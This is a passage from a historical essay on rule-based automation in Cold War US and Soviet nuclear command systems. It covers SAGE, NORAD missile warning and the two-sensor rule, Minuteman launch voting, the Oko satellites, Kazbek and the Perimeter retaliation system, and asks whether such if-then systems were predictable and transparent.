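# Rule-based AI in Cold War nuclear command systems: predictability, transparency and the limits of written rules

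## What rule-based AI is and what nuclear command systems had to do

Rule-based artificial intelligence (AI) is software that follows instructions people wrote in advance, usually in the form "if this happens, then do that". During the Cold War, the Soviet Union and the United States used such programs to watch for missile attacks and pass on launch orders. The Soviet Union also built Perimeter, a system to send launch orders if the country lost its leaders. Writers on nuclear policy often call these programs predictable and transparent, and often add that they fail when events fall outside their rules. The Cold War record can be used to test both claims. The results matter now because armed forces are considering newer AI that learns from data for some of the same work.

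### A rule, a threshold and an action

A rule-based system is a program built from if-then instructions. For example, many vaccines spoil if they get warmer than 8 °C, so an engineer might fit a pharmacy refrigerator with an alarm that follows one rule: if the temperature stays above 8 °C for ten minutes, then telephone the pharmacist on duty. The condition is a temperature reading, the threshold is 8 °C for ten minutes, and the action is the call. The engineer chose the numbers, and the alarm cannot change them. Anyone who has the rule and the temperature readings can work out when the phone will ring. But if the thermometer breaks and reads 20 °C, the alarm calls the pharmacist even though the vaccines are fine. If the refrigerator freezes the vaccines, which also ruins many of them, the alarm does nothing, because the engineer wrote no rule about cold.

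Larger programs chain rules together, so that the conclusion of one becomes the condition of the next. Expert systems, a commercial success of the 1980s, worked this way. Programmers built them by interviewing specialists in a field and storing their knowledge as a long list of if–then rules.

Machine learning builds the program by fitting it to data. For the refrigerator, an engineer would collect temperature records from many pharmacies, mark the cases in which vaccines spoiled, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match the marks. Those numbers then determine how the program behaves, and no line of it need contain the figure 8 °C. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), contrasts hand-coded systems, which work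 by clear rules and logic, with learned systems, whose designers can see the inputs and outputs but have trouble following the computation in between.

### Five tasks in thirty minutes

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the sensors, computers, links, people and procedures that warn of attack and carry launch orders. First, satellites and radars detect missiles in flight. Officers at command posts then assess whether the attack is real, how big it is and where it is heading. The political leadership, which in the United States means the president, decides what to do. If the decision is to launch, communications links transmit the order in a form that crews can decode and authenticate, and the crews launch.

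A chapter of *MX Missile Basing*, published by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment in 1981, works through this chain for a hypothetical force that would fire its missiles before incoming warheads could destroy them. The chapter does not cover the arrangements then in service, but the same flight times and infrared physics applied to them. A large missile's motors give off hundreds of kilowatts of infrared radiation for some minutes after launch. Satellites can detect this from a great distance, so command posts would know almost at once how many missiles had been launched, what types they were and roughly where they came from. More complete information generally comes later. At first, command posts would know much less about the targets. After several more minutes of tracking, staff might be able to tell whether the missiles were bound only for the central United States, where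 the silos are, or also for the coasts. Radars near the United States predict impact points far better, but only from about fifteen minutes after launch.

The nuclear disarmament campaign group Global Zero (2020) puts the first satellite detection at one minute after launch in its timeline of a present-day Russian attack. The table lists that figure with the Office's estimates for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and for missiles from submarines near the US coast, on the assumption that all the missiles are launched at the same moment.

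| Minutes after launch | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | A satellite detects the missile's hot plume | Global Zero |
| 5–10 | Submarine missiles could hit Washington and other coastal targets | Office of Technology Assessment |
| 8–15 | Submarine missiles could hit the central United States | Office of Technology Assessment |
| About 15 | Radars begin to give accurate impact points | Office of Technology Assessment |
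| A few minutes before 30 | Last moment for a launch order to reach the missile crews | Office of Technology Assessment |
| About 30 | ICBM warheads reach the US silos | Office of Technology Assessment |

Estimates of the time left for a decision differ. The Office put it at less than fifteen minutes. A 1975 RAND report, included in the National Security Archive's declassified document collection *Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), calculated that Minuteman missiles, the main US ICBMs, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. A government that waited for the radars at minute fifteen and allowed seven minutes for the launch would have had roughly eight minutes to assess the reports, reach the president and get an answer. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) estimates that a president today would have two to three minutes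 at best to weigh the options once staff have established that the attack is real.

Some officials were not alarmed by such figures. In 1961 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, assured a senator that fifteen minutes' warning would be enough to assess the information, hold an emergency conference, send the order, and launch all the alert bombers and a good part of the Atlas missile force.

### Launch on warning and the fear of decapitation

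According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Rethinking Land-Based Nuclear Missiles* (2020), the United States kept its silo-based ICBMs on high alert, ready for quick launch, because better Soviet missiles made them increasingly vulnerable. Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after sensors detect an attack but before its warheads arrive. US planners also used the term "launch under attack", which the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined in the same way. In *Loose Cannons*, the former Minuteman launch officer Bruce Blair (2020) lists launch on warning as one of three wartime contingencies in the US posture; another is a counterattack after absorbing the enemy's strike. Blair recalled practising launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974, when the first dedicated warning satellites were coming into use.

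Launching missiles on warning had opponents inside the US government from early on. Missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled, and a National Security Council study from around 1960 questioned whether US doctrine would permit launching them on a warning system's information alone. In 1979 William Odom, of the White House national security staff, objected that the warning systems were not good enough to establish that the silos were under attack. Harold Brown, then defence secretary, still supported the option, having argued since 1970 that it would make an attack on the silos look risky to Moscow. The National Security Archive finds no definitive documents on the Soviet side. The available information suggests that Soviet leaders at first thought their own warning systems too poor for a quick launch, and that the option had become more plausible by the early 1980s.

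With so few minutes available, any time a machine saved on detection or transmission could go to the people who had to assess and decide. Boulanin and colleagues report that planners expected automated detection to bring radar information to leaders sooner, giving them longer to consider a counterstrike.

Another reason for automation was fear of a decapitating strike, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut them off before they can order retaliation. A submarine's missiles could reach Washington before the radars had reported on the ICBMs. The Office of Technology Assessment thought engineers could make the sensors, command posts and links virtually impossible to destroy or disrupt, but nobody could guarantee that competent leaders would have access to them in every circumstance. The Office noted that designers would have an easier job if people other than the president could order a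 launch, or if the government settled its response in advance and had it "wired into" the missile system. A prewired response is an if–then rule, with the attack as the condition and the retaliation as the action.

Soviet leaders had the same worry, but more acutely. In an essay for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, edited by Boulanin (2019), John Borrie of the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research writes that in the first half of the 1980s they feared a US first strike would cut off their command and destroy most of their forces. They also feared that President Reagan's proposed missile defences would stop any missiles they still managed to launch. These fears led them towards Perimeter. In *A Stable Nuclear Future*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect more generally that the more a country fears for its ability to retaliate,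 the more attractive it will find autonomous systems, despite their risks. The fear has persisted since the Cold War. According to the Institute for Defense Analyses, one circumstance in which a president might benefit from being able to act promptly is the need to use US weapons before an enemy destroys them or disables US command and control.

Neither reason led planners to automate the whole chain. Borrie compares NC3 to a dumb-bell. One weight is detection and early warning, the other is everything that follows a decision, and both are often highly automated. The bar between them is assessment and decision, which people still carry out, as far as outsiders know. An arrangement in which a person must act before the system can take its next step is usually called a human in the loop. Boulanin and colleagues identify only two situations in which Cold War planners considered automating command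 itself: active missile defence, where people would have no time to respond, and a decapitating strike. In its 2025 posture statement, quoted at length in Mishra and Reiner's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025), US Strategic Command still promises a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use.

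### Automatic, automated and autonomous

Boulanin and colleagues collect competing definitions of "automatic", "automated" and "autonomous" systems. An automatic system, such as a robotic arm in a factory, responds mechanically to a sensor, follows a set procedure and cannot cope with uncertainty in its surroundings. Automated and autonomous systems can both handle some variation, but experts disagree about how they differ. David Mindell, a historian of technology, sees a difference of degree, with an autonomous system being a more complex and intelligent kind of automated system. In 2016 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, distinguished them more sharply. It said an automated system obeys "prescriptive rules that permit no deviations", while an autonomous one can devise courses of action and choose among them by itself to reach a goal.

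Machines can also be sorted by how they arrive at an output. Reactive systems follow if–then rules. Deliberative systems use a model of the world and a measure of success to search for a plan that scores well. Learning systems improve with experience. Boulanin and colleagues concede that in practice it is hard to say which term fits a given machine. Cold War equipment is one of the easier cases. Borrie finds it hard to recognise much autonomy in how it worked, and it was automated by the Board's definition.

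If an automated system is by definition one that obeys fixed rules without deviation, then anyone who has the rules and the inputs can predict its output. Whether the officers in a particular command post had both is a factual question that the definition doesn't settle.

### The claim about rule-based AI

Vladislav Chernavskikh summarises the common view in a background paper for SIPRI (2024). On this account, rule-based AI has been part of NC3 since the Soviet Union and the United States used it in the Cold War. Its operations are "predictable and transparent" and tied directly to rules in which developers set the conditions, thresholds and actions. It suits narrow tasks such as merging data from several sensors, identifying a missile's launch and trajectory for human operators to validate, and transmitting launch orders securely. It works fast, consistently and without interruption. Its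 weakness is that people must continuously and extensively update the rules for the system to handle new situations.

Predictability is the degree to which someone who knows the rules and the inputs can say beforehand what the system will do. The refrigerator alarm is perfectly predictable in principle. Transparency is the degree to which a given person can find out what the rules are and why they produced a given output. A pharmacist who has never seen the engineer's instruction can learn very little from the alarm about why it rang. Updating the rules requires someone to notice a gap and write a better rule. With the refrigerator, this can happen after the first batch of vaccine freezes, but a nuclear warning system may not leave anyone the chance to correct its rules after a first failure.

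The claim is worded more confidently than its support justifies. Chernavskikh cites Borrie's essay for the Cold War history, and that essay reports numerous faults and false alarms in both sides' warning systems. Chernavskikh gives no reference for the sentence about predictability and transparency. Mishra and Reiner similarly write that security planners have historically preferred systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable, but their footnote cites a software company's web article on probabilistic and deterministic results. Neither passage offers evidence from a working warning or launch system. The claim may still be right, since it follows fairly naturally from what a rule is, but it needs to be checked against the systems actually used.

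### Whether to call it AI

Specialists disagree about whether these systems were AI. Horowitz and colleagues count them as "first wave" AI, a label from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, for programs in which people write down their knowledge as a structured set of if–then rules. They report that such programs have been used for decades in nuclear operations, as well as in airline autopilots and nuclear power plants. They think these programs often improve reliability in predictable settings but often perform poorly in novel ones.

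Borrie uses the word "AI" more sparingly and says the essay is not about AI technology as such. Borrie writes that Dead Hand, as Western writers usually call Perimeter, ran on simple if–then conditions and was "more like an automated telephone exchange" than anything intelligent. Boulanin, the volume's editor, nevertheless writes in introducing the essay that the two superpowers used AI and automation in their nuclear weapon systems.

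The comparison with a telephone exchange is less conclusive than it seems, because an automatic exchange may itself count as AI. Borrie also quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 described AI as the science of making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. An automatic exchange arguably fits that description, since human operators once connected calls by listening to the caller and plugging in cords. Borrie remarks that the description is too broad to be of much use. Boulanin and colleagues trace the confusion to people calling the newest computer technology AI only until it is in wide use.

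Loose use of labels has already led to a contradiction. Mishra and Reiner class expert systems as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, and recommend them for nuclear command for that reason. Elsewhere in the same primer, they say that expert systems use machine learning and improve with experience. A program that changes with experience may later give a different output for the same input, which a deterministic system cannot do.

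Whether if–then programs count as AI affects what people infer from the history. If they do, nuclear forces have used AI for more than half a century. An advocate of adding machine learning can then present it as the next step in a long practice, and a critic can present every Cold War false alarm that came from a computer as a failure of AI. Both overlook the difference between a threshold that an engineer wrote down and a pattern that a model learned from data. The definition also changes what a promise about AI covers. A government that pledged to keep AI out of launch decisions would have to examine if–then equipment that may have been in service for decades if it followed Horowitz and colleagues' usage, but could leave all of it in place under a narrower one.

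## Automated warning and order transmission in the two superpowers

The oldest equipment in the US nuclear command system that applied if–then rules was designed to detect bombers. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, dates the system's first component to 1955, when the United States and Canada began building the Distant Early Warning radars across the Arctic. Until the late 1950s, headquarters still planned to send orders to the nuclear bomber bases over commercial telephone lines and long-range radio.

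The Arctic radars followed a very simple rule, which was to sound an alarm whenever an aircraft entered the area they covered. Engineers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre near Boston, designed them this way because the screens were blank most of the time. Technicians no longer had to watch the screens around the clock, and fewer than twenty of them could keep a typical site running. The alarm showed only that an aircraft was there, so people further south had to establish whether it was a Soviet bomber or a lost airliner.

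### SAGE and the bomber threat

The Air Force built the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), a nationwide network of radars, computers and command posts that tracked aircraft and steered fighters and missiles towards any that officers judged hostile. Its first computer went into operation in New Jersey in July 1958, and the network reached full strength in 1963. SAGE had no role in launching any US strike on the Soviet Union, though some of the weapons it directed, such as the Bomarc missile, could carry nuclear warheads. It was the first system of its size in which designers had to decide how to divide tasks between computers and people.

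Each direction centre covered one sector. The Boston sector, for example, ran from Maine to Connecticut and hundreds of miles out to sea. Radars sent their readings to the centre as digital pulses over telephone lines. The centre's computer put the readings onto a single map, calculated each aircraft's position and velocity, and kept the tracks up to date.

Much of the aircraft identification was automatic too. Under the procedures in IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), aircraft with the right equipment identified themselves by radio signal. All military and commercial flights had to file flight plans, which the computer continually matched to the radar tracks. It counted each time an aircraft strayed from its planned course and alerted the staff. Aircraft crossing the coast also had to keep to set corridors and use prearranged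 check words and manoeuvres.

Officers made the final identification and chose which weapons to send. In *Sage*, a paper that SAGE centres handed to visitors, Everett, Zraket and Bennington call these tactical judgements that required human operators. They add that people could recognise certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than any computer of the time. Once an officer had committed a fighter, the computer applied its rules again. It predicted where the fighter and the bomber would meet, sent the pilot directions by voice or data link, and corrected them as new radar reports came in. In one early trial a computer steered a B-26 through its autopilot, and the pilot sighted the target and let the autopilot complete the interception. Fighter crews reported the results of an attack, and the centre used their reports to work out whether it needed to send more weapons.

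The rules also constrained the operators. More than a hundred officers and airmen worked in each centre, most of them at consoles where they could request extra information or key in instructions. If the program rejected an instruction, a small screen on the console showed the operator why. The program also ran to a fixed timetable. Every air-defence routine ran at least once a minute, and many ran every few seconds. When there was little air traffic, the program waited for the next scheduled run, so the pace of updates did not depend on the amount of traffic.

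Each computer installation weighed 250 tons and drew 3,000 kilowatts. It had 49,000 vacuum tubes according to Lincoln Laboratory, or almost 60,000 according to Everett and colleagues. It contained two identical computers, so that one could take over if the other failed, and both were down together for an average of under four hours a year. The program had 25,000 instructions in 1955, by Lincoln Laboratory's count, and Everett and colleagues later put it at 75,000. Only about a quarter of the early instructions dealt with air defence. The rest helped programmers write, test and document that quarter. The whole project cost more than the Manhattan Project.

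Lincoln Laboratory tested the idea on a smaller network around Cape Cod. In the first series of full exercises, in the winter of 1955–56, 50 aircraft flew against Boston, and 24 of the 62 interceptors sent up reached them. By 1957 the interception rate was close to 100 per cent, as long as the number of interceptions stayed within the system's capacity. The trials showed that the rules could handle heavy traffic and complicated manoeuvres. But because the bombers were American and flew in planned exercises, the trials gave much less evidence of how the system would cope with an enemy trying to jam the radars or overload the computer.

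The Air Force used SAGE into the 1980s, although Borrie's essay for SIPRI describes it as shelved soon after it was built. According to the Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense*, missiles had replaced aircraft as the main threat by 1963, which made the system's value questionable, but some sites stayed in service until 1982. MIT Lincoln Laboratory dates the end of operations to 1983, and MITRE, which took over the engineering in 1958, also places the system's replacement in the 1980s. Borrie's description fits some individual sites better. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the sector around Grand Forks, North Dakota, closed in 1963, the year the network was completed.

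### Missile warning and the two-sensor rule

Fighters could not stop a ballistic missile, so missile warnings were mainly useful to the people who might order retaliation. In the United States, these warnings went through the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint headquarters with Canada inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Its first large missile-warning radars, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, stood at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England. A declassified history by NORAD (1964) records that Fylingdales became fully operational on 15 January 1964. Staff already knew that missiles arriving at angles below 15 degrees might escape detection in gaps between the sites, and they wanted more radars to fill those gaps. The first Defense Support Program warning satellite followed in 1970.

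By the 1980s, many of the sensors did a good deal of sorting before anyone at NORAD in Colorado saw a report. According to *Defensive Watch* (1985), an article by an Air Force staff officer in Air & Space Forces Magazine, a radar at MacDill Air Force Base in Florida followed a simple if–then rule: it sent its data to NORAD if the target's characteristics indicated a submarine-launched missile. Cobra Dane, a radar in the Aleutian Islands, checked each target against other data and calculated where a missile would land. The Pave Paws radars on the east and west coasts reported the type of object, its launch time and the predicted time and place of impact. The radar operator then added a judgment of how much confidence to place in the report, which the rules did not supply.

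At NORAD an officer, the Command Director, took the next step and contacted sensor sites around the world to find out whether the launch was a threat. At the same time the Pentagon's command centre opened a Missile Display Conference, a call that linked it to NORAD and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and ICBMs. The Command Director told everyone on the call whether the missile threatened North America. NORAD went through this routine for foreign launches in general, including tests, so its officers had plenty of practice at judging that a launch was not a threat.

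Officers who could not dismiss a report could convene a Threat Assessment Conference, which brought in more senior commanders. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* includes a conference from October 1979, when a radar in Oregon registered an object arriving from space as a submarine-launched missile. The next level was a Missile Attack Conference, which would have included the president.

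Satellites usually gave the first sign of an ICBM launch. NORAD's practice was to take no significant action until a non-satellite source had verified the launch. Later US instructions call this "dual phenomenology", a term that appears in the Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534 16 Missile EW and NC3*. The two sensors have to detect different physical effects. A satellite detects heat from the motor, while a radar detects radio waves bouncing off the missile or warhead. Something that fools an infrared sensor, such as a bright reflection, should not affect a radar.

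Checking satellite alarms against radar can give strong protection when the two systems' false alarms are unrelated. Suppose each system produces one false alarm a month, at random, and officers treat two alarms as confirming each other if they come within ten minutes. A false radar alarm would then seem to confirm a false satellite alarm only if it fell within a particular twenty minutes of the roughly 43,000 in a month, which would happen about once in 180 years. But if both sensors' reports pass through the same computer, one fault there can produce both false alarms. Two false warnings, one in 1979 and one in 1980, came from NORAD's computer equipment and not from its sensors.

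Confirmation also took time, since radars detected an ICBM some minutes after the satellites did. This may be why NORAD allowed an exception to the two-sensor requirement. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, officers could act on one source if its evidence came early and was substantial, so someone had to judge what counted as substantial. Unlike the rule in the Florida radar, the two-sensor requirement was a rule for people, and they were allowed to depart from it.

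### From headquarters to the silo

Sending an order is easier to automate than assessing a warning, because the sender and the receiver can agree the format in advance. The US Air Force's Strategic Automated Command and Control System (SACCS), first used in the 1960s, carried messages between Strategic Air Command's headquarters in Nebraska and its bases and missile launch centres. A controller at headquarters entered a message, and the computers checked it for errors, looked up the addressees and routed it to them. The receiving crew had to decode and authenticate an order before acting on it. The rules in SACCS determined where a message went, but not whether anyone should send it. The system still ran on 1970s computers with eight-inch floppy disks when the US Government Accountability Office examined it in 2016.

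Planners expected an attack to cut many of the ordinary links. Larsen describes a Minimum Essential Emergency Communications Network, a set of backup links meant to keep working when others failed. The Emergency Rocket Communications System was one of the more unusual links. From 1963 the Air Force kept small rockets in Nebraska with radio transmitters in place of warheads, and in 1967 it began moving the transmitters to Minuteman missiles in Missouri. On orders from headquarters, a crew would record a message in the transmitter and fire the missile. The transmitter would then broadcast it over a very wide area for up to half an hour, and any bomber or missile crew that heard it would authenticate the order as usual. The Air Force retired the system in 1991. The Soviet Union also used rockets as transmitters in its Perimeter system.

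The last set of rules, which published histories of the Minuteman force describe in outline, governed the missiles themselves. A squadron had fifty missiles and five underground launch centres, with two officers on duty in each. Both officers had to turn their keys together, and the switches were too far apart for one person to turn both. Turning the keys in one centre sent the missiles a launch vote but did not fire them straight away.

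If two centres in a squadron voted to launch, the missiles launched. If only one voted, a timer started, and any other centre could send a command to stop the launch. If none did before the time ran out, the missiles launched on the single vote.

If one crew tried to start a war without orders, the delay gave the other four time to see the vote on their equipment and block it. A crew left with nobody to vote with, because an attack had destroyed the other four centres, could still carry out a genuine order by waiting. The weakness was that the delay would also run out if the other four crews were alive but cut off from the missiles, and so unable to block an unauthorised vote. The engineers accepted that risk so that one surviving centre could fire the whole squadron.

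### Soviet radars and the Oko satellites

According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the Soviet Union decided in 1967 to develop a prototype warning complex, which entered service in August 1970. The complex had a command post near Moscow and two Dnepr radars, near Murmansk and Riga, to detect missiles coming from the north. Designers later aimed for an unbroken ring of radars around the country, with backup equipment, separate power supplies and communications spread over a wide area.

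Ryabikhin, who served in the Soviet Air Force, also describes how the warning system shared data with the network that tracked objects in space. That network kept a catalogue of satellites and debris, which reduced false alarms. The principle can be written as a rule that works as long as the catalogue is up to date: if a radar return fits the path of a catalogued object, do not report it as a missile.

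Satellites were to provide the earliest warning. The first test satellite of the Oko ("Eye") system went up in 1972, and the system formally entered service in 1982. The satellites sent infrared data to a control centre south of Moscow, where computers searched it for a source whose brightness and movement fitted a missile in powered flight. The designers originally planned two channels for judging what the satellites detected, one automatic and one in which an operator would look at the picture, but they later dropped the operator's channel.

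Ryabikhin reports that the designers concluded the algorithm should decide. They reasoned that highly qualified specialists had developed, tested and kept improving the algorithm, while an operator had much less training and could perform differently depending on mood and other circumstances.

The Soviet system automatically passed each warning's threat level up the chain of command. The operator then reported by a separate channel that an automatic warning had gone out, and could argue that those further up should block it because it was mistaken or unimportant. The warning went out without the operator's approval, so hesitating did not stop it.

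### Signal, Kazbek and the briefcase

The Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the land-based missiles, at first used a simple command system like the artillery's. Sending a launch order was slow because duty officers had to open sealed packets and compare codes. From around 1970 the Rocket Forces brought in Signal, a family of automated systems that sent a small set of fixed commands down the chain of command and returned confirmation that they had arrived. Later versions reached closer to the crews who would fire the missiles. Like SACCS, Signal used rules to transmit orders that people gave.

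Kazbek, which came into service in the mid-1980s, connected the political and military leadership to these systems. Its portable terminal is Cheget, which newspapers call the nuclear briefcase. According to Ryabikhin, the Russian president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each have one. They use it to send command posts a code permitting the use of nuclear weapons, and the permission takes effect only when the code has come from at least two of the three terminals. In Soviet times, the general secretary of the Communist Party had the terminal now assigned to the president.

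This is a voting rule like the one in the Minuteman fields, but applied at the top of the chain of command. In the United States the president could authorise a launch alone and the votes came from the missile crews, whereas in Kazbek the votes came from the leaders. If Kazbek worked as Ryabikhin describes, no Soviet leader could have given permission alone. The rule checked only the leaders' codes, not whether they had agreed freely or had good information.

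It is less clear what Soviet crews had to do once the permission and the order had arrived. According to Ryabikhin, the ability to send orders directly to the launchers belonged to a fifth generation of equipment, which the Rocket Forces planned to introduce after 2016. Blair, the former Minuteman officer, maintained that the General Staff could already fire silo missiles by remote control by the end of the Cold War. If he was right, the Soviet Union, unlike the United States, could launch missiles without a person carrying out the last step.

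### One warning in each country

The table shows how these systems would have carried a warning of an ICBM attack from sensor to missile in the mid-1980s. It leaves out Perimeter and the bombers.

| Stage | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Rule: satellites and radars report signals that fit a missile | Rule: satellites and radars do the same, with the catalogue of space objects as a filter |
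| First assessment | Person: the Command Director questions the sensor sites and judges the threat | Rule: the system sets the threat level and sends it upward. Person: an operator may argue for blocking it |
| Confirmation | Person: officers wait for a second kind of sensor, unless the first gives early and substantial evidence | Rule: radars report the final part of the flight. Person: senior officers weigh this with the satellite warning |
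| Decision | Person: the president | Person: the leaders with Cheget terminals. Rule: permission needs codes from two of them |
| Transmission | Rule: SACCS and backup links deliver the order | Rule: Signal delivers the order |
| Launch | Person: crews authenticate the order and turn their keys. Rule: the missiles count votes and run the timer | Person: crews carry out the order, unless the General Staff fires the missiles remotely |

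The two systems differed most in how they first assessed a warning. In the American system, an officer had to vouch for a warning before anyone treated it as an attack. The Soviet system sent warnings up the chain with the threat level already set, so an officer who doubted one had to persuade others.

American data also moved without anyone's approval, so the contrast with the Soviet system was only partial. NORAD's computers forwarded radar reports to Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon. Officers there could therefore see an apparent attack before NORAD's Command Director had assessed it, though they were supposed to wait for that assessment. In 1980 a faulty chip put false attack signals on the screens at both headquarters. NORAD then added an automatic validity check on every message and arranged to monitor both headquarters' displays at the same time as its own.

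### Why the designs differed

The United States had more time for a human check because its allies let it put radars in Greenland and England, far forward on the routes Soviet missiles would take. These radars could confirm a satellite report fairly early. The Soviet Union had no comparable sites near North America, so its radars stood at the edge of its own territory and detected missiles only in the final part of their flight. From 1983 it also faced US Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could arrive in around ten minutes. Such short flight times put pressure on designers to remove people from the chain but did not force them to. Soviet submarines put Washington under at least as much time pressure, and the United States still kept the Command Director.

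The satellites also differed. American ones sat above the equator and looked down at the Earth, so their sensors and computers had to pick out a missile's plume against sunlit cloud. Early Soviet detectors were not good enough for that, so the Oko satellites followed elongated orbits and viewed the US missile fields at a slant, where a rising missile would appear against the blackness of space just beyond the Earth's edge. This made the detection rule simpler, but the satellites covered only the missile fields and could not warn of launches from submarines. The quality of the satellites helps explain why Soviet designers needed their ring of radars, but not why they trusted the algorithm over the operator. Weaker satellites would seem to be a reason to keep the operator's visual channel.

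Central control probably explains more. Soviet leaders wanted authority over nuclear weapons to stay in Moscow, and any officer who handled a message might delay it, misread it or act alone. Automatic relays reduced the number of officers involved. According to Ryabikhin, maximum automation of warning messages was one of the system's design principles. The American system had no such overall plan. Larsen writes that the Air Force and the Navy built incompatible networks for their own forces, and that for years the Air Force added equipment whenever someone identified a need. By one count, the American system has as many as 160 component systems. People often had to pass reports between such parts, and they could question a report before sending it on.

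Engineers in the two countries also drew opposite conclusions about operators. Everett and colleagues kept operators in SAGE because people could recognise patterns that a computer could not. The Soviet designers removed the visual channel because operators were less expert than the people who had written the algorithm. Both arguments have some merit. A specialist with years to work calmly can think through cases that would confuse a tired officer at night, but has to imagine them beforehand, whereas the officer can look at the case that has actually come up. SAGE's designers also had an easier choice, because bombers took hours to arrive and operators had time to check again.

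## Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation after a decapitating strike

A Soviet launch order had to come from the leaders who held the Cheget terminals. If an attack killed them before they gave the order, the automated links below them would have had nothing to transmit, however many missiles survived. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation. Its main parts were sensors, a bunker with a small crew, and rockets that carried radio transmitters over the missile fields. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a few retired officers and engineers, who disagree about whether it could have ordered a launch without human approval.

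### Why the Soviet Union built it

The Soviet Union needed such a system because it had chosen to ride out a nuclear attack and then retaliate. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, traces that choice to the second half of the 1960s, when rival design bureaus were promoting different missiles and different ideas of how to use them. A high-level commission settled the dispute by recommending this strategy. Planners also considered launch on warning but rejected it. The strategy required hardened silos and a command system that could still deliver orders after the warheads had landed. The command system's designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as improbable as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

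Petr Topychkanov, in another essay in Boulanin's SIPRI volume, writes that the Soviet government decided in 1974 to develop Perimeter. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had allowed each superpower to defend two areas against missiles. A protocol signed in July 1974 cut that to one, and the Soviet Union chose Moscow. Only the threat of retaliation protected the rest of the country, so both the missiles and the means of commanding them had to survive a first strike.

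The 1974 date means that Soviet fears of the Reagan administration, which Borrie uses to explain the system, cannot have started the project, though they may have helped to get it finished. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, told the American researcher John Hines about an older fear. According to Hines and Mishulovich's *Summary of Interview*, Korobushin firmly believed from the mid-1970s to the mid-1980s that the United States was able and willing to strike first.

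Vitalii Kataev, a former Central Committee defence official, pointed out in the same conversation that the Pershing II missiles in Europe could not reach most Soviet missiles. He concluded that their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow. If he was right, a Pershing attack would have killed the people authorised to launch the Soviet missiles but left most of the missiles intact.

### The exercise of 13 November 1984

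On 13 November 1984, US intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles launched forty minutes apart. They looked like an unremarkable test. Almost nine years later, Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, told readers of *The New York Times* that the Soviet Union had been rehearsing retaliation after the loss of its leaders. The exercise ran as follows:

1. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a "fail deadly" message to a special radio station in the Moscow military district. The message contained part of the codes that normally prevent lower-ranking officers from launching missiles. Once the station had it, the station could operate independently.
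2. The station sent a launch order to a communications rocket, an SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site.
3. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order from space.
4. One SS-18 launched from its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. The tracking data are independent evidence that the launches took place. The exercise also gives good reason to think that a rocket could deliver a launch order to a missile in its silo. It was a much weaker test of the earlier steps, because nobody set off a nuclear weapon for the sensors to detect and the officers taking part knew that Moscow had not been destroyed.

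The Independent reported that other specialists whom *The New York Times* consulted thought Blair's account unlikely, though by no means impossible.

Borrie and Topychkanov both say the system entered service in 1985, eleven years after the decision to develop it. Parts of it may have been ready sooner. Korobushin mentioned a system developed in 1977 that could order missile launches, and compared it favourably with the American flying command posts. He did not say whether it was an early form of Perimeter.

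### From activation to launch

The leadership had to activate the system first. According to Podvig, Soviet forces physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. To change that, the leaders would use their Cheget terminals to send a "preliminary command", which opened the channels for a later launch order. It also allowed a reserve command post to issue the order itself under certain conditions. Since the preliminary command did not launch anything, Podvig thinks the leaders could have sent it without being sure that an attack was under way.

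Blair gives the General Staff a larger role. In his account, it activates the system, and the military already hold all the codes they need for a full-scale attack. Korobushin did not say who would activate the system. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin answered that it was not on and would be activated only during a crisis. Kataev then remarked that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a crisis, even a "pre-wartime period", and had kept somebody on duty every night. The first condition therefore depended on how a few officials judged the political situation.

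Next, sensors had to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Borrie lists seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors. Korobushin spoke of light, radioactivity and overpressure, and Viktor Surikov, an engineer who says he designed the trigger, named seismic, light and radiation sensors. All three include radiation, but none explains how strong a signal had to be or how many sensors had to register one. Those thresholds would have determined how easily something other than an attack could satisfy the condition.

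The system also had to lose contact with the General Staff. Blair describes electronic devices that registered a break in communications. Podvig gives a stricter condition, that the reserve post had to establish the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post. A device can directly detect a dead line, but whether the people at the other end are dead has to be inferred.

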